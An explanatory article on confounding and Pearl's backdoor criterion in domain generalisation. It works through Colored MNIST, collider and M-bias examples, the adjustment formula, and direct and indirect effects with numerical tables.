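# The backdoor criterion and confounding in domain generalisation when the causal graph is unknown

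## Predicting in new domains and drawing causal graphs

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, so that it also works on a source absent from training. Each source is called a domain, or an environment. Models often fail because they rely on correlations that hold in the training domains but not in the new one. Many proposed remedies come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if something were changed. They use a causal graph, a drawing of which variables influence which, to identify the correlations that will hold in new domains. A standard problem is confounding, where two variables are correlated because a third influences both. The backdoor criterion is the standard rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed so that only the effect of interest remains. Applying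 it requires a causal graph, which researchers in domain generalisation usually have to guess.

### The task

Write X for the input (an image, say), Y for the label the model has to predict, and E for the domain. Each domain e has its own distribution P(X, Y | E = e), and R^e(h) is the average error of a model h in that domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the goal as a worst case:

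$$\min_h \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(h)$$

The best model is the one with the lowest error in its worst domain, where the worst is taken over all domains that could arise, not only those with data. Arjovsky and colleagues interpret this set broadly and mention a domain in which the Sun has been switched off. No model could predict well in every conceivable domain, so each method has to assume that something stays the same across domains. A causal graph is one way to write down that assumption.

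In domain generalisation, the model gets no examples from the new domain, whereas in the neighbouring problem of domain adaptation it gets a small number of unlabelled ones, as Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) explain in *Domain Generalization*. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for the unseen domain. They usually leave out one domain, train on the others and test on the one left out, as *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) does. The baseline for every method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that pools the data and minimises the average error.

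A standard example in the field is a network trained to tell cows from camels. If most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it will fail on a cow standing on sand. Arjovsky and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment. In their version, 80% of the cows in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, so the link between cow and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them.

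In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give some evidence for this story. They ran a commercial image tagger on a few photographs of cows. It returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for a cow on a beach. (Later papers sometimes say they trained a network on cows and camels, but they did not.) Their main experiment used images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten camera sites and tested it at those sites and nine new ones. The error was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at the new sites was still more than twice as high, so the wide background cannot fully explain the difference.

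### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Domains can differ in two ways that call for different treatment. In diversity shift, the new domain has features that are absent from the training data, as when a model trained on photographs of horses is tested on sketches, cartoons or paintings of them. In correlation shift, the features are all familiar, but an attribute Z that used to go with one label now goes with it less often, or goes with a different one. Confounding arises in this second case. A camel on grass is an example if the training set contained both camels and grass.

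Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into two numbers. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and let z range over the features that do not determine the label. Some of those features occur in only one of the two distributions; call that set S. The rest occur in both; call that set T. Then

$$D_{div} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

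$$D_{cor} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain. The definitions assume that the labels are equally frequent in training and test and that the same rule assigns them. When Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities on existing datasets, one of the two was close to zero in most cases. The wildlife camera data and PACS, a benchmark with several visual styles, showed mainly diversity shift.

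The well-known example of a cow on a beach can be classed as either diversity shift or correlation shift, depending on what one takes the attribute to be. If the attribute is the type of background and the training set had no beaches, the beach is a new background and the shift is one of diversity. If the network registers only "beige", the beach is no different from other sand in the training set, and the shift is one of correlation.

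### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset in which the correlation shift is known exactly, and many later papers test their methods on it. They started with MNIST, a standard set of grey images of handwritten digits, and gave digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that even a classifier that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label after flipping 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

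For someone who has only the two training domains, the most accurate rule on the pooled data is to predict the label from colour alone. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the domains as having 30,000 images each, so colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled data. When shape and colour point to the same label, both rules give the same prediction, which is right 94% of the time. When they point to different labels, either colour is right and shape wrong, which has probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, or shape is right and colour wrong, which has probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is therefore right in 0.2125 / 0.325, or about 65%, of these conflicts.

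| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go against colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |

Shape is the best guide in the worst case, although it is not the best in any single domain. No other rule that uses only shape and colour, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than 75% accuracy across all three domains. Ordinary training would still favour colour if the training domains were kept separate, because when shape and colour conflict, colour is right more often in each of them (75% of the time in the first, 57% in the second). The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label falls from 90% in the first domain to 80% in the second. By Ye and colleagues' measure of correlation shift, with colour as the attribute and the two labels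 equally common, the training domains are 0.1 apart, and the test domain is 0.75 from the two pooled.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reached the same result on a version reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They also computed the squared loss in the test domain, which was 0.985 for the predictor that is best on the training data, 0.375 for shape alone, and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero. The first predictor does worse than always outputting zero because it relies confidently on colour.

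Real networks come close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The test accuracy is well below chance but above the 10% of the pure colour rule, presumably because the network still used shape for some images. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

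### Graphs and structural equations

The recipe for Colored MNIST is already a causal model. Such a model consists of one assignment for each variable, called a structural equation, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some random noise. With D for the digit on the page and Z for the colour, the assignments are:

- Y ← 1 if D is 5 or more, otherwise 0, with a 25% chance of a flip
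- Z ← Y, with a 10%, 20% or 90% chance of a flip, depending on E
- X ← an image of D in colour Z

The graph has an arrow into each variable from everything on the right-hand side of its assignment. This gives D → Y → Z → X, plus D → X and E → Z. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting variable. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. Here, Z and X are both descendants of Y.

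In the two-bit version, Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and then derive both shape and colour from it (shape ← Y → colour), whereas in the original recipe the digit comes before the label. If the two halves of the digits are equally common, each combination of shape, label and colour has the same probability under both recipes, so nobody could tell from those three variables alone which recipe produced the data.

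### Chain, fork and collider

Any path through a graph is made up of three-variable pieces, of which there are only three kinds. Holding a variable fixed means looking only at cases where it has the same value.

In a chain, A → M → B, A influences B through M, and the two are associated unless M is held fixed. Digit shape, label and colour form such a chain in Colored MNIST. In the pooled training data, shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of images, compared with the 50% expected if they were independent. Within a domain, holding the label fixed removes this association, so among images labelled 1, for example, shape gives no information about colour.

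A fork, A ← U → B, has a common cause in the middle. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) uses a fork to explain why cows and pasture appear together in pictures. The country where a picture was taken influences both the animal and the landscape, and Switzerland has more cows than camels and more pasture than desert. In an invented example, half the pictures come from a country where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are grass, and half come from a country where both figures are 10%. Animal and landscape are independent within each country. Across all the pictures, 82% of those with grass show a cow. Within the first country, 90% of pictures show a cow whether or not there is grass, and within the second, 10% do. Holding the middle variable fixed therefore removes the association, as it does in a chain.

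The collider, A → C ← B, behaves the other way round, because the path carries no association until somebody holds C fixed. Suppose animals and landscapes are independent, with each cow as likely to stand on sand as on grass, and a picture editor keeps every cow on grass and every camel in a desert but only one in nine of the odd combinations. In the resulting collection, 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow. Animal and landscape are linked only because the editor's choice depends on both. Selection of this kind holds a collider fixed, because the dataset contains only the cases somebody kept, and whoever analyses it may not know this. Holding a descendant of a collider fixed has a weaker version of the same effect. If people download only the pictures the editor keeps, then sorting a larger archive by downloads also links animal with landscape.

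Papers disagree about which causal pattern the cow example illustrates. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation to selection bias, while Ilse and colleagues attribute it to a common cause. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) draw arrows from animal to background and from background to image, which makes the background the middle of a chain. More generally, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes the spurious correlations behind correlation shift to a latent variable associated with both the features and the labels. All these explanations are compatible with a training set in which nine out of ten pictures with grass show a cow.

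### Seeing a value and setting it

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the correlation between the frequency of storks and the human birth rate to distinguish prediction from intervention. The frequency of storks may be a good predictor of the birth rate, but a politician could not raise the birth rate by importing storks.

Causal inference marks the difference with the operator do(). P(Y | Z = z) is the distribution of Y among cases where Z happens to equal z, while P(Y | do(Z = z)) is the distribution of Y if somebody set Z to z, whatever its usual causes. The operator replaces the assignment for Z with a constant, which removes every arrow into Z from the graph and leaves the others alone. In the example of the two invented countries, the probability of a cow given that the picture shows grass is 82%. If someone laid turf under every animal,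 it would be 50%, the overall share of cows, because turf has no effect on species. Ilse and colleagues stress that such an intervention takes place in the world, not on data already collected. Intervening on landscape would mean physically moving a cow to a desert.

The operator matters for prediction because one can think of a new domain as the old one after an intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues show what follows with three assignments, in which N(0, v) is random noise with mean 0 and variance v:

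- X₁ ← N(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)
- X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

A linear regression of Y on X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). In a domain with σ² = 10 these weights are 0.09 and 0.91, so nearly all the weight is on X₂, which is an effect of Y. With σ² = 20 they change to 0.05 and 0.95. A regression on X₁ alone, the cause of Y, has the weight 1 in every domain. If somebody sets X₂ to a million in a new domain, the two predictors that use X₂ are off by nearly a million, while the one that uses only X₁ has the same error as before. Its error is larger in the training domains, however, because it ignores X₂, which is very informative there.

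### Does the label cause the input?

In that example, the model's input included one cause and one effect of the label. Often the input contains only causes or only effects. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the input causes the label, X → Y, and anticausal when the label causes the input, Y → X. Their causal example is using a genomic sequence to predict how a cell splices its RNA. Their anticausal example is recognising a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image.

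The causal direction between X and Y determines which probabilities we can expect to stay the same in a new domain. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism from cause to effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If X causes Y, P(Y | X) should then stay the same when the inputs are distributed differently, although a model fitted to limited data may still need adjusting because it fits best where its training inputs were dense. If Y causes X, P(X | Y) should stay the same, but P(Y | X) changes whenever the label becomes more or less common. For example, suppose that in every hospital a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a tumour and 10% of those without. In a hospital where half the patients have a tumour, a patient with a shadow has an 89% probability of having a tumour. In a hospital where one patient in ten has a tumour, that probability is 47%.

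Researchers disagree about the causal direction between images and labels. Ilse and colleagues hold that most domain generalisation tasks are anticausal, meaning that they predict a cause from its effects, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that many classifiers turned out to do this. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with an invented dialogue in which one student takes the opposite view. He argues that the labels in most image datasets come from annotators who look at the image before writing the label, so the image causes the label. His companion replies that when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy, the label does not come from the image. Both are right about their own example, which suggests that the causal direction depends on how someone produced the labels and not on what the images show.

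Colored MNIST fits neither description neatly, because the digit affects the label and the label affects the colour. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) doubted that human-labelled data often contain an attribute caused by the label, as colour is in the original dataset. They therefore built three more versions. In one, a confounder links colour and label; in another, selection links them; and in the third, a hybrid, a confounder and the label both affect the colour.

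## Backdoor paths and the backdoor criterion

A common cause, such as the country that influences both animal and landscape, can correlate two variables that do not affect each other. If one does affect the other, the common cause adds to their correlation or subtracts from it, so the correlation alone does not show how large the effect is. For any pair of variables in a graph, the backdoor criterion tests whether holding certain variables fixed would leave only the effect of one on the other. Here A is the cause, B is the outcome and W is the adjustment set, the set of variables to hold fixed. In Colored MNIST, A could be the digit and B the label, or A the label and B the colour.

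### Finding and blocking the paths

A path between A and B is a sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point, and that passes through no variable twice. The procedure has three steps:

1. List every path between A and B.
2. Keep the paths that begin with an arrow into A. These are the backdoor paths, and any association along them is not an effect of A on B.
3. Decide for each backdoor path whether W blocks it.

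For the last step, Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives an exact rule. W blocks a path if the path contains at least one variable that fits either description:

- it is a collider on that path, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in W
- it is not a collider on that path, and it is in W

The word "any" matters because conditioning on a single descendant of a collider is enough to open the path at that collider. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) words the collider part as "not conditioning on all the descendants of that collider", which a reader could take as permission to condition on some of them.

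Pearl illustrates the rule with a graph that has the arrows C₁ → C₃ → A, C₁ → C₄, C₂ → C₄, C₂ → C₅ → B, C₄ → A, C₄ → B and A → M → B. Of the five paths between A and B, A → M → B carries the effect of A on B, and the other four are backdoor paths.

| Backdoor path | W empty | W = {C₄} | W = {C₃, C₄} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ← C₄ → B | open | blocked | blocked |
| A ← C₃ ← C₁ → C₄ → B | open | blocked | blocked |
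| A ← C₄ ← C₂ → C₅ → B | open | blocked | blocked |
| A ← C₃ ← C₁ → C₄ ← C₂ → C₅ → B | blocked | open | blocked |

C₄ is a collider only on the last path, so adjusting for it closes the other three paths and opens that one. Also adjusting for any other variable on the last path closes it again, so {C₃, C₄} and {C₄, C₅} both work, as Pearl notes, and so do {C₁, C₄} and {C₂, C₄}. Suppose C₄ had a further effect D, and somebody adjusted for D instead because C₄ was hard to measure. The first three paths would stay open and the fourth would open too, so judged by the number of open paths, this would be worse than not adjusting at all.

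Large graphs have too many paths to list by hand. Pearl points out that one can erase all the arrows out of A, so that only the backdoor paths between A and B remain, and then test whether W separates A from B. He also describes a test by Lauritzen and colleagues that does this without listing the paths. In the remaining graph, one keeps only A, B, W and their ancestors (the variables from which arrows lead forwards to them), joins any two variables that share a direct effect, drops the arrowheads, and checks whether every route from A to B goes through W. With W = {C₄}, joining C₁ to C₂ creates the route A – C₃ – C₁ – C₂ – C₅ – B, which avoids C₄. Adding C₃ to W blocks this route.

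### Pearl's two conditions

In Pearl's definition, W satisfies the backdoor criterion relative to the ordered pair (A, B) if

- (i) no variable in W is a descendant of A, and
- (ii) W blocks every path between A and B that contains an arrow into A.

Pearl credits the criterion to a paper he published in 1993. The three steps above check only condition (ii), so condition (i) must be checked separately. For example, the graph A → M → B has no backdoor paths, so every set meets condition (ii), including {M}, even though holding M fixed would remove the effect of A on B. When W fails condition (ii), the result is unblocked confounding, which is association between A and B along a backdoor path that W leaves open.

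Both conditions refer to the graph, so the answer depends on the graph being correct. Its strong assumptions are the missing arrows, since each one means that some variable has no direct influence on another. Pearl writes that observational studies usually cannot test these assumptions. He also shows that, unless one assumes a particular form for the equations, adding an arrow can make an effect impossible to compute but can never make an effect computable if it wasn't already. A researcher who is unsure about an arrow can therefore include it as a precaution, but may then find that no adjustment set is left.

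### The adjustment formula

The two conditions correspond to two steps in a short derivation. Start by splitting the outcome under an intervention according to the value w of the adjustment set:

$$P(b \mid do(a)) = \sum_w P(b \mid do(a), w)\, P(w \mid do(a))$$

By condition (i), nothing in W is an effect of A, so setting A leaves the distribution of W as it was, and P(w | do(a)) = P(w). By condition (ii), nothing except the effect of A links A to B among cases with the same w. Setting A to a and finding it at a then give the same probabilities for B, so P(b | do(a), w) = P(b | a, w). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

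$$P(b \mid do(a)) = \sum_w P(b \mid a, w)\, P(w)$$

The ordinary conditional probability P(b | a) is the same sum with P(w | a) in place of P(w). Adjustment changes only the weights. It weights each value of W by its probability in the whole population instead of its probability among cases with A = a.

As an example, let W be a fair coin that influences both A and B. A is 1 with probability 0.8 if W = 1 and with probability 0.2 if W = 0, and P(B = 1) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5W. The only backdoor path is A ← W → B, and W blocks it. Among 1,000 cases, the expected numbers with B = 1 are these:

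| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| W = 0 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All cases | 350 of 500 (70%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The raw difference is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The formula gives W = 1 and W = 0 equal weight, so P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and P(B = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The adjusted difference is 0.2, which is the coefficient of A in the rule for B. The remaining 0.3 arises because W = 1 raises the probability of B by 0.5 and occurs in 80% of the cases with A = 1 but only 20% of those with A = 0.

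Now suppose that in a new domain A depends on the coin in the opposite way, so that A = 1 with probability 0.2 if W = 1 and 0.8 if W = 0, and nothing else changes. The raw difference becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so a predictor that learned the raw association in the original domain would have the wrong sign. The adjusted difference is still 0.2. It would also stay at 0.2 if W = 1 became rarer, but only because A has the same effect at both values of W. If the effect of A depended on W, the average effect would change with how often W = 1.

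Researchers adjust by matching cases with similar W, by regression, by weighting, or by "doubly robust" methods that combine the last two. Weighting counts each case 1/P(a | w) times. The 400 cases with A = 1 and W = 1 count 1.25 times each, and the 100 with A = 1 and W = 0 count five times each, so both groups have a weighted size of 500. The result is 550 out of 1,000, or 0.55 again. As *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* explains, the graph adds only a criterion for choosing W to these techniques.

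### Overlap

The formula uses P(b | a, w) for every value of W that occurs, so every value of A has to occur at every value of W. This requirement is called overlap. Pearl includes it in his definition of a computable effect by considering only distributions in which every combination of values of the observed variables has positive probability. Suppose A always equalled the coin. B would then have probability 0.8 when both are 1 and 0.1 when both are 0, and any way of dividing the difference of 0.7 between A and W would fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind would not help. Photographs in which no camel stands on grass have the same problem if we want to hold the animal fixed and vary the landscape.

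Overlap can also hold in principle but leave too few cases for a reliable estimate. If A were 1 in 99% of the cases with W = 1, only about five of the 500 such cases would have A = 0, yet those five would supply half the weight in the estimate of P(B = 1 | do(A = 0)). The standard error from those five cases alone would be about 0.11, more than half the size of the effect. Adding every available variable to W makes this problem worse, even when all of them are harmless according to the graph, because each one divides the data into smaller groups.

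### Confounders and correlation

Statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally described a confounder as a variable associated with both the cause and the outcome. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) used graphs to show shortcomings in the traditional criteria, and VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compared six definitions. They wanted a definition under which adjusting for all the confounders removes the confounding, and each confounder helps to remove or reduce the bias in at least some combination with other variables.

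Adjusting for a variable because it is correlated with both A and B can bias an estimate of A's effect on B. Suppose the graph is A ← U₁ → C ← U₂ → B, where C precedes A, and U₁ and U₂ are unobserved. C is correlated with A through U₁ and with B through U₂, so it can be mistaken for a confounder. It is actually a collider on the only backdoor path, which is blocked unless we adjust for C. Adjusting for C opens the path and biases an estimate that would otherwise be correct. This error is called M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

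"A variable that blocks a backdoor path" is a better definition of a confounder, but it also fails. VanderWeele and Shpitser give a graph in which C₁ influences A, B and a third variable C₂, and C₂ influences A. C₂ blocks the path A ← C₂ ← C₁ → B, but adjusting for C₂ alone leaves A ← C₁ → B open. In their numerical example, the true effect of A is 0.25, the raw difference is 0.266, and adjusting for C₂ alone moves the estimate to 0.269, further from the truth. Adjusting for C₁ blocks both paths and makes adjusting for C₂ unnecessary.

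They define a confounder in terms of adjustment sets. An adjustment set is sufficient if there is no confounding given that set, and minimally sufficient if no proper subset of it is sufficient. A confounder is any variable that precedes A and belongs to at least one minimally sufficient set. Requiring it to belong to all of them would be too strict. If adjusting for either of two variables is enough to block the only backdoor path, neither variable belongs to every minimally sufficient set, so there would be confounding without a confounder. Under this definition, a confounder need not be a common cause. In the example A ← C ← U → B from *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020), C affects B only through A, but adjusting for C still removes all the confounding by the unrecorded U.

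Some analysts drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. VanderWeele and Shpitser give an example where this rule fails. A single common cause raises P(B = 1 | A = 1) from its causal value of 0.3 to 0.4 and P(B = 1 | A = 0) from 0.2 to 0.3. The difference is 0.1 with or without adjustment, so an analyst following the rule would drop the variable, although both unadjusted probabilities are 0.1 too high. This is harmless for estimating the difference, but not for predicting B after an intervention.

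### How much M-bias matters

M-bias is the main argument against the common advice to adjust for every variable recorded before the cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum have defended that advice, while Pearl, in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, urged great caution. They disagreed over a study of smoking (A) and lung cancer (B) that also records seat-belt use (C). Pearl argued that seat-belt use could reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which affects the risk of cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, the graph is an M, and adjusting for seat-belt use introduces bias.

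Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how large the bias would be in linear models. All variables have variance 1, and A has no effect on B. Let α, β, γ and δ be the coefficients on the arrows U₁ → A, U₁ → C, U₂ → C and U₂ → B. A regression of B on A alone correctly gives zero. If the regression also includes C, the coefficient of A becomes

$$-\frac{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}{1-\alpha^2\beta^2}$$

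The bias is close to a product of four numbers below 1. It is −0.0016 if all four are 0.2, −0.008 if they are 0.3, and still only −0.07 if they are 0.5. It becomes serious near the limit of what the model allows. When all four are about 0.71, U₁ and U₂ determine C completely and the bias reaches −0.33.

Ding and Miratrix then relaxed the M shape. If the two hidden causes are correlated, the unadjusted estimate is biased too. When that correlation and the coefficients are all 0.2, adjusting for C reduces the bias by almost 30%. If C also influences A and B directly, it is both a confounder and a collider. With all six coefficients at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. When they varied the six coefficients together, keeping them equal, adjusting was better over 74.9% of the permitted range. In the seat-belt example, they expected income and family background to shape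 both attitudes, and thought that the attitude to health and safety probably also affects smoking directly. If it does, and all the coefficients are equal, adjusting for seat-belt use is always better. They concluded that adjusting for all earlier variables is reasonable in linear systems except in extreme cases.

Ding and Miratrix's calculation is convincing for weak or moderate influences, and it shows that an M in the graph is not by itself a reason to leave a variable out. But the 74.9% is a share of a mathematical range, not the probability that adjusting will help in a real study. The conclusion also depends on near-deterministic relations being rare, which they say is true in the social sciences. Such relations are more common in image data, where an attribute may match the label nine times out of ten.

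Adjusting for a variable that influences A and has no other connection to B can also do harm. Suppose C → A and a hidden U influences both A and B, so that no available set removes the confounding. In a linear model with unit variances and coefficients of 0.8 on C → A, 0.4 on U → A and 0.5 on U → B, the bias without adjustment is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adjusting for C removes the 64% of the variance in A that comes from C and is unrelated to U, and the bias grows to 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. They add that even without a hidden U, adjusting for such a variable may make the estimate less precise, whereas adjusting for a variable that influences only B can make it more precise.

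### Adjusting for something the cause affects

Reversing the arrow between W and A in the coin example makes W a mediator, on the path A → W → B. A is now the fair coin, and W is 1 with probability 0.8 if A = 1 and 0.2 if A = 0. The rule for B and the expected counts in the table stay the same, but the effect of A on B is now the full 0.5, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 goes through W. Adjusting for W gives only the direct effect, 0.2. Adjusting for a variable that merely reflects the mediator causes a smaller error. If D copies W correctly 90% of the time, adjusting for D gives 0.34.

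Adjusting for a collider that comes after the cause can create an association where there is no effect. In the graph A → C ← U → B, A has no effect on B. Let A and U be independent fair coins, let C be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4U, and let B be 1 with probability 0.9 if U = 1 and 0.1 if U = 0. The raw difference in B between A = 1 and A = 0 is zero, which is the true effect. Adjusting for C gives −0.15, because among cases with the same C, those with A = 1 are less likely to have U = 1. Cinelli and colleagues call the path through C a backdoor path, but it begins with an arrow out of A, so it is not one by Pearl's definition. Condition (i) excludes C because C is a descendant of A.

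Adjusting for an effect of the outcome can also cause error, which matters for attributes such as colour. In Colored MNIST, a digit of 5 or more raises the probability of label 1 from 25% to 75% in every domain, an effect of 0.5, and no backdoor path joins digit and label. Colour is an effect of the label, and adjusting for it gives a wrong estimate that varies between domains, with 0.21 in the first training domain and 0.35 in the second. However, Cinelli and colleagues note that if A has no effect on B, adjusting for an effect of B does not create an apparent one, so the adjusted analysis can still test for zero effect.

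If A → C and C has no effects of its own, adjusting for C adds no bias, though it may make the estimate less precise. Adjusting for a descendant of A can even help when the sample is already selected. In the graph A → C → S ← U → B, if the dataset contains only cases with S = 1, this selection opens the path through the collider S. Adjusting for C closes the path, which allows an estimate of the effect among the selected cases.

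### The complete adjustment criterion

Pearl's criterion excludes harmless descendants along with harmful ones, so it is sufficient for adjustment but not necessary. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives an example with a drug (A), an outcome (B) and long-term alcohol abuse (W). If the drinking came before the drug, it influences both A and B, and W must be in the adjustment set. If it came afterwards, the graph has an arrow from A to W but none from W to B, because doctors measured the outcome before liver damage could build up. W then fails condition (i), but the formula still gives the right answer. W is independent of B given A, so P(b | a, w) equals P(b | a) and averaging over W changes nothing. A researcher who does not know which came first can therefore adjust for W in either case.

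To cover such cases, Shpitser and colleagues replace both of Pearl's conditions. Call a path causal if all its arrows point forwards from A to B. For a single cause, their adjustment criterion requires that

- W contains no variable that lies on a causal path after A, and no descendant of such a variable, and
- W blocks every path between A and B that is not causal.

The first condition rules out mediators and their effects. It also rules out effects of B, because B is the last variable on each causal path. The second condition applies to all backdoor paths and also to paths such as A → C ← U → B. An effect of A that is connected to no other variable satisfies both conditions.

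Shpitser and colleagues proved that this criterion is complete, meaning that the adjustment formula is correct in every model with the given graph if and only if W meets the criterion. When W fails it, the formula can still be correct for a particular dataset because biases can cancel, but nobody could know this from the graph alone.

With a single cause A, the wider criterion admits more sets but does not make more effects computable, because removing the descendants of A from any valid set leaves a set that satisfies Pearl's two conditions. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) also finds the criteria equivalent for deciding whether a valid set exists. Shpitser and colleagues also stated the result for several causes at once, but *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) shows that, with several causes,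 a valid set can exist when no backdoor set does. For example, suppose A₂ influences A₁ and both influence B. If somebody sets both causes, no adjustment is necessary. But Pearl's definition, applied to each cause separately, requires a set that blocks A₁ ← A₂ → B, and the only variable that could block this path is A₂, which can't be in the set because it is one of the causes.

The front-door criterion, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends, uses a mediator to compute effects in some graphs where no adjustment set works. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) covers the case where a researcher knows only a class of possible graphs.

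Another result from Shpitser and colleagues reduces how much of the graph a researcher has to know. If any valid adjustment set exists among the recorded variables, then one valid set consists of all recorded ancestors of A or B, except A, B and the variables on causal paths between them. The researcher must know which variables are causes of A or B and which of those are mediators, but not how the remaining variables influence one another. This rule leaves out C in the M graph because C is an ancestor of neither A nor B. The rule does not establish that a valid set exists, and none does if an unrecorded variable directly influences both A and B.

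## Confounder, mediator or selection: what a correlation with the label can mean

In the coin example, reversing the arrow between W and A left every count in the table unchanged but raised the effect of A on B from 0.2 to 0.5. A correlation between a label and another attribute of an image is ambiguous in the same way. The grass in a picture of a cow is part of the label's effect on the image if the cow is the reason for the grass, for instance because farmers keep cows on pasture, but not if cows and grass both depend on the country. Stating this difference exactly requires splitting an effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that does not.

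### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), defined this split in a way that also works when effects do not simply add up. In his main example, a drug (A) causes headaches, so patients on the drug take more aspirin (M), and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The outcome (B) is recovery. B(a, m) is the outcome a patient would have if we set A to a and M to m, and M(a) is the amount of aspirin the patient would choose if we set A to a.

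Suppose that 80% of patients who take both the drug and aspirin recover, and 20% of all other patients do. Without the drug, 10% of patients take aspirin, and with it 70% do. Those who take aspirin do not otherwise differ from those who don't.

| Effect of the drug | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[B(1, M(1))] − E[B(0, M(0))] | 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42 |
| Controlled direct, nobody takes aspirin | E[B(1, 0)] − E[B(0, 0)] | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
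| Controlled direct, everybody takes aspirin | E[B(1, 1)] − E[B(0, 1)] | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| Natural direct | E[B(1, M(0))] − E[B(0, M(0))] | 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Natural indirect | E[B(0, M(1))] − E[B(0, M(0))] | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |

A controlled direct effect gives every patient the same dose of aspirin, so there is one such effect for each dose. The natural direct effect lets each patient keep the dose they would take without the drug. A manufacturer who wanted to remove the side effect would need the natural direct effect, which is the benefit that would remain if the drug no longer caused headaches. Here that benefit is only 0.06 of the original 0.42. For the natural indirect effect, patients go without the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken on it. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable fixed cannot remove a direct arrow from A to B.

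The natural direct and indirect effects in the table add up to 0.06, but the total effect is 0.42. The other 0.36 arises only when a patient takes the drug together with the extra aspirin, and Pearl's definitions count it in neither effect. Some papers, including *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), define the indirect effect with the cause switched on, as E[B(1, M(1))] − E[B(1, M(0))], which here is 0.62 − 0.26 = 0.36. With this definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. According to the same paper, Robins and Greenland had called these two quantities the pure direct and the total indirect effect, and Pearl preferred "natural" because the mediator varies as it naturally would.

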